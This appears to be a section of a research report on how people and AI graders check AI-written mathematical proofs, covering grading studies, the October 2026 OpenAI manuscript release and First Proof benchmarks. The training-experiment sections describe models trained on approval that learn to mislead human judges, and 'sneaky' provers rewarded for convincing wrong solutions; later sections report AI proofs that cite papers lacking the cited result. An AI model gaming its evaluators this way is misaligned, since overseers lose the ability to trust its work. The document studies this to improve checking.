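If a marking scheme leaves out a necessary step, graders who follow it may all fail to look for that step. Ma and colleagues had an AI model write a scheme for each problem, listing the steps that should earn points. Their experts judged about 85% of these schemes to be reasonable and of high quality, and were free to depart from them. When the researchers gave an AI grader a different scheme from the one the experts had used, its scores moved further from the experts' scores. Some of the agreement between graders may therefore come from using the same scheme.

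Researchers disagree about whether checkers should see a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld one because it might bias labellers towards a single route to the answer, while Zheng and colleagues provided one because their annotators hesitated without it. A reference can help checkers find where a solution goes wrong, but it can also make an unfamiliar valid method look like a mistake. Checkers who recognize the reference's method in a solution may also assume that the details match. Pandit and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Gonzalez and colleagues all told their graders to accept valid alternatives.

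The direct tests of reference solutions used AI graders instead of people, and their results differ. Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight AI judges the official solutions and found only small changes in accuracy that could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues found a clearer benefit when AI graders scored proofs from 0 to 7. The average error of one grader, o3, fell from 1.68 points with no help to 1.33 with a reference solution and 0.96 with a marking scheme as well. The task may explain the difference, since a grader can use a reference solution to see how much of a proof is missing, even if it doesn't make a particular error easier to see.

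### AI graders and proofs that look complete

Experts catch some of the mistakes that AI graders make. Ma and colleagues built a grader called ProofGrader, which takes the median of five scores from o3. They inspected 50 proofs on which at least two of the five scores differed from the experts' score by two points or more. ProofGrader gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps in justification. It scored proofs too low about as often as too high, for instance by penalizing an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof.

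This evidence is about an AI grader and doesn't show that experts are misled in the same way. The researchers could tell that ProofGrader had given too much credit only because the experts had scored those proofs lower. If a proof had misled the experts too because it looked complete, their scores would have matched ProofGrader's, and the proof would not have been among the 50.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested seven AI judges against their experts' verdicts and found a similar problem on university-level proofs. The judge they considered strongest, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

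Overall pass rates can hide such mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, close to the experts' 67.7%. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. It disagreed with the experts on about 21% of the proofs, but the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out in the total. Two human graders with the same pass rate could disagree just as often, so a project needs to compare their verdicts proof by proof.

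## Experiments on whether training makes wrong steps more convincing

People's judgments of AI solutions also influence how models write later solutions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people judge a sample of a model's answers, and a second model, the grader, learns to imitate their judgments. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the grader scores highly.

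Suppose a share c of the model's answers is right, and the judge approves right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The share of answers that earn approval is

ca + (1 − c)b

If half the answers are right and the judge approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the model gets approval 60% of the time. It can raise that to 70%, for the same reward, either by getting three quarters of its answers right or by still getting half of them wrong but writing the wrong ones so convincingly that the judge approves 60% of them. At the original approval rates, each percentage point increase in right answers raises approval by only 0.4 points, the difference between the two rates. It wouldn't raise approval at all if the judge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

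### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how well people judged a model's work before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. Neither task involved mathematical derivations, and the models were small even for 2024.

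| Task and grader | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grader trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, grader trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, grader that ran the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

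The models' true accuracy barely rose, and if we treat it as constant, we can work out from the totals which answers gained approval. In the programming task, approval and wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the first reading experiment, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 percentage points, as a share of all answers, while approvals of right answers fell by about 5, so people had become worse at telling the two apart, not just more willing to agree.

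People put at least as much effort into checking after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. But the trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence sounded more plausible. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. A reader who checks a derivation by trying a few easy numbers could be misled in the same way.

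Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval reward, rather than training in general, caused the harm.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from how Wen and colleagues set up the training. The training code cut the reading passages so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer, and the grader didn't see the passage. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and different instructions. Accuracy then rose above 70%, and the model no longer gained reward without becoming more accurate. They did not repeat the tests with people or the programming experiment.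 Wen and colleagues replied that cutting texts short is common in training, and that hiding the passage imitates a judge who has no time to read it.

In the formula, a and b are nearly equal for a grader that can't see the passage. The original reading experiments therefore show what training on approval can do when the grader can't recognize a right answer, but not how often ordinary training creates that situation. This situation could arise with derivations if the judges can't follow the proofs they grade.

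### Training solutions to be checkable

Researchers at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school word problems with known answers and two AI models, a large prover and a small verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. Each round had two stages:

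1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples that the prover had written so far.
2. The prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned the most for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned the most for wrong solutions that did.

The wrong solutions then became training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next. In theory, the game can reach equilibrium only if the helpful prover's solutions are always right and accepted, and no wrong solution can fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues proved this for provers that can produce any solution, an ideal that real models only approximate.

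For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers had 75 people judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and equal numbers of right and wrong ones. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgments. For comparison, they also trained the prover, the model that writes the solutions, with a reward for right answers alone. People judged that model's solutions more slowly than the starting model's and made nearly twice as many errors.

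With checkability training, people's accuracy at checking solutions improved over the rounds and ended level with their accuracy on the starting model's solutions. But the prover solved only about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for right answers. According to OpenAI, checkability training raised the model's accuracy by half as much as training only for right answers did, which implies that the starting model solved about 40%.

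The model trained only for right answers was not rewarded for persuading anyone. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People therefore judged their correctness poorly for a different reason than in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where the arguments became smoother. The human results also combine right and wrong solutions in one accuracy figure, so they don't show whether people missed more errors or rejected more sound solutions.

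The wrong solutions from the sneaky role are closer to fluent but flawed derivations. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then contains the error 5 × 9 = 36. A later one gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is all correct, but it starts from a false premise that a reader can find only by going back to the problem.

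People were less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or tiredness may have affected it. The pilot also included solutions from a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, not for being right. This was the closest the study came to testing approval training on derivations. People's accuracy on these solutions did not change significantly over three rounds, but a pilot this small and flawed could easily have missed an effect.

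The method's success also depended on how the game was set up. With one alternative reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions developed recognizably different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to spot the style instead of the errors. Training also went badly when the verifier was a tenth of the size used in the main experiment, or as large as the prover. It is therefore unclear whether checkability training would still work if the model were far more capable than its readers.

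### Reasoning models and later versions of the game

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could write up the solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with small models on school mathematics. They trained a solver to get right answers, then trained a "translator" to turn its working into a solution that a small verifier could check. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for their version of the original prover-verifier game. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

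A translator has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. In Kim and Lee's theory, the translator then gets more reward for making the wrong answer convincing, and the only protection is a verifier that can't be fooled. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most research on verifying AI output either uses the verifier for training or assumes that it judges correctly. The paper's own model allows for a checker who makes mistakes.

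Many current reasoning models, like Kirchner and colleagues' comparison model, learn from a reward for right answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on 40 kinds of task. They removed the stated answer from its reasoning and asked a second AI model to work out the answer, once with the question and once without it. If the two answers match, the reasoning alone probably contains enough information to settle the answer. Matches became less common on 17 of the 40 tasks. Adding rewards for the quality of the reasoning reversed the decline without lowering accuracy. But the match rate doesn't measure error detection, because a clear derivation of a wrong answer can also produce a match.

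In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak AI models longer and longer portions of the working from 12 reasoning models, and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. More accurate reasoning models tended to produce less useful working (correlation −0.39), and the length of the working explained little of this. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, ranked first for accuracy and eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The researchers used only working that led to right answers, so the results don't show how convincing the models' mistakes were.

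None of these 2026 experiments measured how well people find errors. Evidence from human judges on the effects of training still comes mainly from the two 2024 studies, which used models much weaker than current ones and gave judges tight time limits.

### Are the remaining errors just subtler?

A model's errors can become harder to find even if nothing in its training rewards persuasion. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Readers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, or 78 of the 100. A better model makes 5 obvious errors and 15 subtle ones. At the same rates, readers catch 9 of the 20. The detection rate falls from 78% to 45%, although no error has become more convincing. Readers also miss fewer errors, 11 instead of 22.

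The best evidence that stronger models make subtler errors comes from AI checkers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 AI models judge one another's solutions. They compared wrong solutions only on problems that every model got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers showed a similar pattern. Weaker models' wrong solutions more often contained obvious faults such as contradictions, while stronger models might miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake.

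Checkers were more likely to reject correct solutions when problems were harder, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones. Difficulty therefore can't easily explain why stronger models' errors were harder to catch. Pandit and colleagues also found that AI checkers identified errors in Olympiad-level proofs more easily when the proofs came from Claude Sonnet 4 than when they came from the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

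If the errors that remain are mostly omissions, people would probably miss more of them too. In the study by Park and colleagues, both readers and AI checkers missed omissions more often than any other type of planted error.

But these comparisons can't rule out an effect of training on approval. The models that Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared had all been trained further to follow instructions, and they differed in much more than problem-solving ability. The preference training that Zhu and colleagues studied made AI raters accept more wrong answers, but it also changed which answers were wrong. Errors in the answer key could also exaggerate the pattern. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct solution is marked wrong, and a checker that correctly accepts it appears to have missed an error.

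Subtler remaining errors can't easily explain Wen and colleagues' results. The model's accuracy barely changed, and the study compared how often people accepted wrong answers only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Subtler errors could explain part of Kirchner and colleagues' results, because the model trained only for right answers solved far more problems than the starting model, so its remaining mistakes may have been harder to find. But that wouldn't explain why its writing became unintelligible.

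### An experiment that could separate the two

To separate the effect of training for approval from that of greater ability, researchers could train two versions of the same model, rewarding one for proofs that experts have confirmed and the other for approval from judges with limited time. They would compare versions that solve equally many problems, showing readers wrong solutions from each to the same problems. If readers missed more errors from the version trained for approval, greater ability could not be the reason.

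The version trained on approval might still make different kinds of error, so a second test would keep the error the same and change only the wording. Researchers could take a derivation with a known first error and have each version reword it without changing any mathematical step. Experts would need to confirm that the error remained and that the rewording had not added explanation or removed a clue. If readers missed the error more often in one version's wording, the wording would be the cause.

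Both tests would also need sound derivations, to measure false alarms, and readers would have to name the wrong step. Measuring a drop in the detection rate from 70% to 60% would take roughly 360 independent judgments of flawed derivations for each version. Some readers should have only a minute and others as long as they want, because a persuasive style may have less effect on readers who have time to check every line.

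## What happened when mathematicians checked AI-written research proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model and claimed progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

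The folder for one of the three, on a problem in algebraic geometry, is dated 18 September. If OpenAI finished the manuscript that day, the error went undetected for 18 days inside the company and about one day in public. Outside readers may have found it, or OpenAI may have kept checking after the release and found it itself.

By 9 October OpenAI had also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and replaced an outdated citation. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper.

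Of the 719 OpenAI manuscripts that remained, 300 (about 42%) had a formal proof of their main result, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports 162 machine-checked papers. That would be 44% of the 372 problems, so the two figures may count different things. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

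### What 17 changed manuscripts show

The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI changed or withdrew in the first three days are 2.4% of the collection, and the three withdrawals are 0.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because most of the manuscripts may not have had a careful reader. The number of flawed manuscripts that people find is roughly

flawed manuscripts × share read carefully × detection rate

If readers carefully checked a random tenth of the manuscripts and caught 70% of the fatal errors in them, the three flawed manuscripts they found would suggest about 43 in the whole collection, or 6%. If they checked half, the estimate would be about nine. These estimates are very rough, especially since the three withdrawals all came from one error. The 0.4% also doesn't show that the AI model is more reliable than human authors, because readers may have checked only some of its manuscripts, while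 the search that found serious errors in 1.5% of recent human papers covered every paper in its sample.

Readers don't choose manuscripts at random either. Experts immediately look at claims about famous problems but may not get to obscure ones for years. Some readers also have aims other than checking. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) went through 38 of the 372 groups of results to collect new lemmas and methods, and left their validity for later study.

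People probably find the easier errors first, such as wrong signs rather than unjustified assumptions. We would therefore learn more about the error rate by having two experts read a random sample of 100 of the manuscripts than by counting withdrawals.

Even the true error rate for the collection would not show how often the model's ordinary output is wrong. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It released results on only 9% of that number. Selection removes many wrong proofs, but the errors that remain are the ones it missed.

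### Errors in proofs whose conclusions survived

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI checker, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

This record is excellent if a reader only wants to know whether the theorems are true, but very poor if they want to rely on the proofs as written. Eleven papers are too few to show that fatal errors are rare. Even if one such preprint in five had a fatal error, a set of 11 would contain none about 9% of the time.

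An earlier audit seems more favourable. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August, and found no surviving, confirmed, substantive error in a principal result. That wording excludes repaired errors, errors in supporting results, and unconfirmed objections, so a collection of papers could meet this standard even if every paper had needed a correction.

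The audit also describes a false alarm. One objection was that a formula seemed to mean the opposite of what it should, but the proof was correct at that point. The typeset source had a bar over a symbol, and the reader's copy lacked it because software had dropped the bar when extracting the text from a PDF. Such a bar can mean "not", so losing it can reverse a statement's meaning.

Later work by other mathematicians can support a result without confirming its proof. For one of the ten, Sienicki and Sienicki found independent confirmation that a conjecture by Alain Connes is false, but nobody had reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim of infinitely many counterexamples. For another, follow-up work examined when two quantities are equal, but this doesn't verify the proof that one is never larger than the other.

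A check that finds no errors is weak evidence that a proof is correct unless we know how often the checker misses errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted manuscript that one AI system had already reviewed when another, OSVerify, found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found no problem. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof. The same caution applies when a human colleague reads a proof and has no objections.

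### First Proof

The First Proof project has experts read every solution, which avoids the problem of unread manuscripts. Its organizers are mathematicians who collect research problems that people have solved without publishing the solutions, and test whether AI systems can prove the results. They began in February 2026 with ten questions from their own research, described in *First Proof* (2026). For this set, they published encrypted answers, let anyone try the questions for a week, and did not grade the attempts.

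OpenAI submitted ten proof attempts. PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, an AI-written news summary, says that experts thought at least five were probably correct. Another seemed correct at first but was later judged wrong. If the experts initially accepted six, one in six of the proofs they accepted was flawed. One mistake is too few to establish a rate, but it shows that experts can miss an error in a research-level proof on first reading.

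The organizers graded the second batch formally. For Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, four AI systems attempted ten problems, each with a known human proof of at most eight pages. One system failed to produce one solution because of a technical fault, which left 39. Thirty specialists graded them without knowing which system had written each one, with two or three specialists per solution. They used four ratings:

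- Essentially flawless: any objections are about style.
- Minor revisions: a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: a flaw that would take significant work to fix.
- Reject: no clear way to save the approach.

The first two ratings counted as a pass. At least one of the four systems passed on seven of the ten problems. On two others, the best solution needed major revisions, and on the last, no system made substantial progress. These are combined results, in which a problem counted as solved even if only one of the four attempts passed, so a mathematician with one solution from one system faced a higher risk of error.

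*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded one system whose proofs contained many errors and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 remaining proofs, three were correct. The other 13 contained 24 errors in total, an average of nearly two each.

The referees seem to have disagreed often, since they agreed on only 16 of the 29 or 30 solutions from the three remaining systems. They judged 13 of those 16 to be flawed, but that rate can't be applied to AI proofs in general, because experts may agree more readily about a clearly bad proof than about one that is nearly right.

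For the third batch, released in October 2026, the organizers tested five systems on ten new problems, again with two or three referees per solution. They scored correctness from −1 to 1 and counted scores of 0.5 or above as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results.

| System | Correct solutions out of ten |
|---|---|
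| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege, using Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five problems left blank |
| Humanize | 0 |

The base rate of errors therefore depends heavily on which system wrote the proof. The reader in the opening calculations catches 70% of flawed derivations and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If every solution that fell short was flawed, a proof approved by this reader would have about a 4% chance of being wrong if it came from ProofCouncil, 12.5% if it came from GPT-6 Astra, and 33% if it came from MerLean. Each percentage is based on only ten problems, but the differences are large enough that a reader would want to know which system wrote a proof.

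The organizers also took the reader's time into account. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong solution could lose points, while a blank answer or a partial result labeled as partial scored zero. If a correct proof earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, a system would gain on average from submitting a proof only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. Siege submitted five solutions and got three right, so a referee wasted less time on its work than its score of three out of ten suggests.

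### Erdős problems and correct answers to the wrong question

A website collects hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and they have become a popular test for AI models. A proof that solves one of them can be free of errors and still not be new. *From Solvers to Research* describes a screening of 700 open Erdős problems that led to answers for 13. Five of the answers seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature.

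The 13 are about 2% of the problems screened. This percentage doesn't measure how often the AI's answers were correct, because the 13 exclude correct proofs that missed the point of the question and don't show how many flawed candidates people had to read. Reading those candidates could take far more work than the short list of successes suggests.

Confusing rediscovered solutions with new ones has already embarrassed OpenAI. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder reports that the wording made it sound as if the model had produced the proofs itself, and that OpenAI's researchers backed down after criticism. Checking a proof line by line can't reveal that someone published the same result decades ago.

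A proof can also establish a different statement from the one intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, includes an example, Erdős problem 728. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must be larger than a fixed small fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n.

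The original statement set no upper limit on a + b, which allowed the solution a = b = n. Both products are then n! · n!, so the first divides the second. Also, a + b exceeds n by n, which is larger than any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough. The corrected statement rules out this solution by also requiring a + b − n to be less than a second, slightly larger multiple of log n.

The short proof has no wrong step, so a reader asked only to look for one would find nothing. The fault is in the wording of the problem, and finding it requires knowing what Erdős meant. A formal proof has the same weakness, because the program checks the proof only against the statement it is given.

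Some genuine solutions are weaker evidence of an AI model's ability than others. *FrontierMath Erdős (2026)* notes that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward changes to known methods. These proofs are probably easier to read than an original argument on a famous problem, because an expert will recognize most of the steps. Experts who can check them may therefore not do as well on harder proofs.

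### What the checkers report

Mathematicians' accounts of reading AI proofs cover only the errors they noticed, and people who had a bad experience may be more likely to describe it.

The First Proof referees repeatedly described AI solutions that covered the routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps. Some solutions cited "standard arguments" for a key claim without giving any. Others cited papers that did not contain the cited result. Graders in IMProofBench reported the same faults, with false claims presented as well-known results.

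This pattern could mislead readers used to human authors, who often spend the most space on the hardest part. To those readers, a page of careful calculation suggests an important step. In the AI solutions, much of the detail was where readers needed it least. The referees had been asked to look for errors, but someone skimming the same proof might take the careful routine work as a sign that the rest was sound.

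Missing references also make checking harder, because a reader who knows the source can concentrate on what the AI model changed. Several solutions to one First Proof problem borrowed wording, terms and labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism. Scientific American describes a similar problem with an OpenAI result whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

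Not all AI proofs are well written, so fluent prose can't fully explain missed errors. Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, said the manuscript he knew best in OpenAI's October release made little sense on a quick reading, according to Signal Desk. Confusing writing might make readers more suspicious, as with the muddled student argument, but it can also make them give up before reaching the error.

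Readers may also have no author to question. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes proof as a dialogue in which a sceptic raises objections and the author has to answer them. OpenAI listed itself as the author on its October manuscripts and named no mathematicians. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. A reader stuck on an unexplained step can report a problem to the company, but can't ask a named author what the step was supposed to mean.

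Reported checking times range from hours to days:

- First Proof's second batch: 30 referees wrote between 78 and 117 reports, mostly at a two-day meeting. That allowed about half to three quarters of a day for each solution of at most 12 pages.
- The unit-distance problem: OpenAI emailed the mathematician Will Sawin an AI proof about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He spent a weekend on it and decided by Monday to write an improved version, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*.
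- A proof about random rotations: in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), the author describes about three days of developing a proof with AI, followed by a day of repairs and consistency checks.
- OpenAI's October manuscripts: DeMillo and Lipton say that mathematicians spend days on the definitions before they can begin to check a proof.

These times cover different kinds of work. Sawin was an expert reading one important proof, and in the random-rotation case the author had guided the AI model throughout. Neither was checking one of hundreds of unfamiliar manuscripts. The random-rotation author also said that AI checks could not replace a human audit, so the proof still needed checking after the day of repairs.

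### Is there enough attention?

DeMillo and Lipton, both computer scientists, argue that the October release will make errors harder to find across mathematics. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a proof becomes trustworthy through a social process, as people read, criticize and simplify it and use it elsewhere. They now add that AI has made proofs very easy to produce, but reading them is still slow. If the number of proofs grows faster than the number of readers, a smaller share of proofs will go through that process.

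*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that the number of mathematical claims is no longer limited by the number of people willing to work them out. Chen reports OpenAI's estimate that each October result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. That is close to the half day a First Proof referee may have spent reading a solution, but a company can run thousands of attempts in the time a referee takes to read one.

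The total amount of reading is large but not impossible. If two people each spent half a day on every October manuscript without a formal proof, the reading would take about 420 working days, or roughly two years for one person. Split among several hundred mathematicians, it would take each of them a day or two. The 420-day figure is probably an underestimate, because many of the manuscripts may be longer and harder than First Proof solutions.

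Finding referees with the right expertise is a bigger obstacle, because an expert in probability can't necessarily check a proof in algebraic geometry. Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each of ten problems. At three referees per problem, 372 problems would need more than 1,100 referees, and only a few people in the world may know enough about some of the topics.

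Other evidence suggests that the process can work quickly. OpenAI withdrew the three flawed papers within a day, Sawin understood and improved a proof over a weekend, and the main conclusions of the 11 preprints remained after revision. An OpenAI spokesperson described correcting the October manuscripts as an iterative process, like that for other research papers, according to 金融界. OpenAI announced the withdrawals publicly and explained the gaps, although DeMillo and Lipton say that it withdrew papers "quietly".

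These cases can't show how long a typical error survives. A count made in the first weeks misses any error that takes years to find, so it includes only errors that were found quickly. Proofs of famous conjectures also attract more readers than most proofs. The fast corrections show that experts can check some AI proofs soon after release, but not that there are enough experts to check them all.

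DeMillo and Lipton say that nobody has a duty to read a manuscript just because a company has posted it, and that its producer must persuade people it deserves attention. But if mathematicians can ignore the manuscripts, then by DeMillo and Lipton's own argument the release need not take up much of their attention. Errors in the manuscripts they ignore would still remain.

These proofs are hardest to ignore for someone already working on one of the problems. Signal Desk reports fears that doctoral students could lose their dissertation topics overnight. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said people in this position can read work that may be wrong, wait for someone else to read it, or wait for a formal proof. A student who waits may lose a year, but one who builds on the result may carry an error from it into their own work, as happened in two of the withdrawn papers.

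DeMillo and Lipton suggest that AI companies present individual results at meetings of the American Mathematical Society. A representative would explain the proof, defend its definitions and answer the audience's questions. This would restore some of the dialogue that Friedman describes and put the company's reputation at risk. But an audience can't check every line during a talk, and the company would choose which result to present. DeMillo and Lipton acknowledge that the society doesn't certify a result as correct by accepting a talk about it.

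A group that campaigns for human mathematics objected to the release itself, saying that nobody had asked for the work and urging mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI, 金融界 reports. Mathematicians who advise the company instead called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. Neither group settles who will read the proofs or whether anyone will pay those readers.

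## Tests of aids for the human checker

If AI writes more proofs than experts have time to read, aids that help a reader find more errors per hour are valuable. Besides the interactive displays and reference solutions described earlier, a reader can ask an AI model for objections, use a tool that marks suspect steps, bring in a second reader, or rely on a version of the proof that a program can check.

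### AI critiques and summaries

An AI critique lists possible faults for a reader to check one at a time. Researchers at OpenAI first tested the idea outside mathematics. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that AI critiques of summaries helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticize computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

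Dekoninck and colleagues tried a similar aid on mathematical proofs in 2025. After the first few hundred proofs, their judges saw summaries written by the AI model o4-mini, which pointed out possible gaps and missing steps but gave no verdict. The judges said the summaries made them much faster and better at finding errors.

To see whether the summaries biased the judges, the researchers also had o4-mini grade proofs. It agreed with the human verdicts about as often before the summaries were introduced as afterwards, so the researchers concluded that there was no bias. Agreement should also have risen if the summaries had helped judges notice real errors that o4-mini could detect, so the lack of change is evidence against a large benefit as well as a large bias.

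The check also might not have detected a useful improvement. By the earlier estimate, a single judge wrongly approved about 5% of all proofs, so catching half of those errors would have raised agreement by at most about 2.6 percentage points. With 500 proofs graded before the change and 4,500 after, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, so the comparison would usually not detect a rise of that size. The mix of problems also changed during the project. The researchers did not report how many false alarms the summaries caused.

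Some AI models now agree with human judges as often as the judges agree with one another. GPT-5's majority verdict over five attempts matched the human verdict on 90.8% of proofs, while two human judges agreed on 90.4%. However, three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of the others'. Readers who want an AI critique may therefore do better to ask a model other than the one that wrote the proof.

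### Tools that mark suspect steps

Chen and colleagues, who surveyed experienced users about long AI reasoning, built a tool called ReasonDiag that shows readers where to look. It splits the reasoning into sentences, uses an AI model to pick out those that make a checkable claim, and links each one to the earlier sentences it depends on. It then runs two checks:

- Facts: the tool searches the web and marks a sentence if the evidence is missing or contradictory.
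- Logic: an AI model translates the sentence and its premises into formulas, and a program tests whether the conclusion follows. Even a small leap or unstated assumption can produce a mark.

The display shows marked sentences in red and draws arcs to the later sentences they affect.

The researchers tested the tool on 13 pieces of AI reasoning, in which human annotators had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it marked 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. A simpler method, asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, marked 66% of the wrong sentences, and 43% of the sentences it marked were wrong.

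Suppose a 100-step derivation has five wrong steps. At its average rates, the ReasonDiag tool would mark 13 steps, including four of the wrong ones. A reader who checked only those 13 could find those four errors with about an eighth of the reading, but would miss the fifth.

If the tool misjudges an early sentence, it may also mark later ones that depend on it, and 44% of its false alarms arose this way. In one example with 154 checkable sentences, it caught every error, but only 5% of its marks were right. The published rates imply seven errors and at least 128 marks, so the reader still had to check nearly all the sentences.

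Sixteen people then tried the tool on two examples. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps, but the researchers did not count the errors participants found or compare them with people reading plain text. One mathematics student used the tool on a 97-step calculation. She followed the red links back from the final answer to a step where the AI model needed to borrow from the thousands digit but did not reduce that digit. Along the way, she focused on the steps labelled as plans, results and answers.

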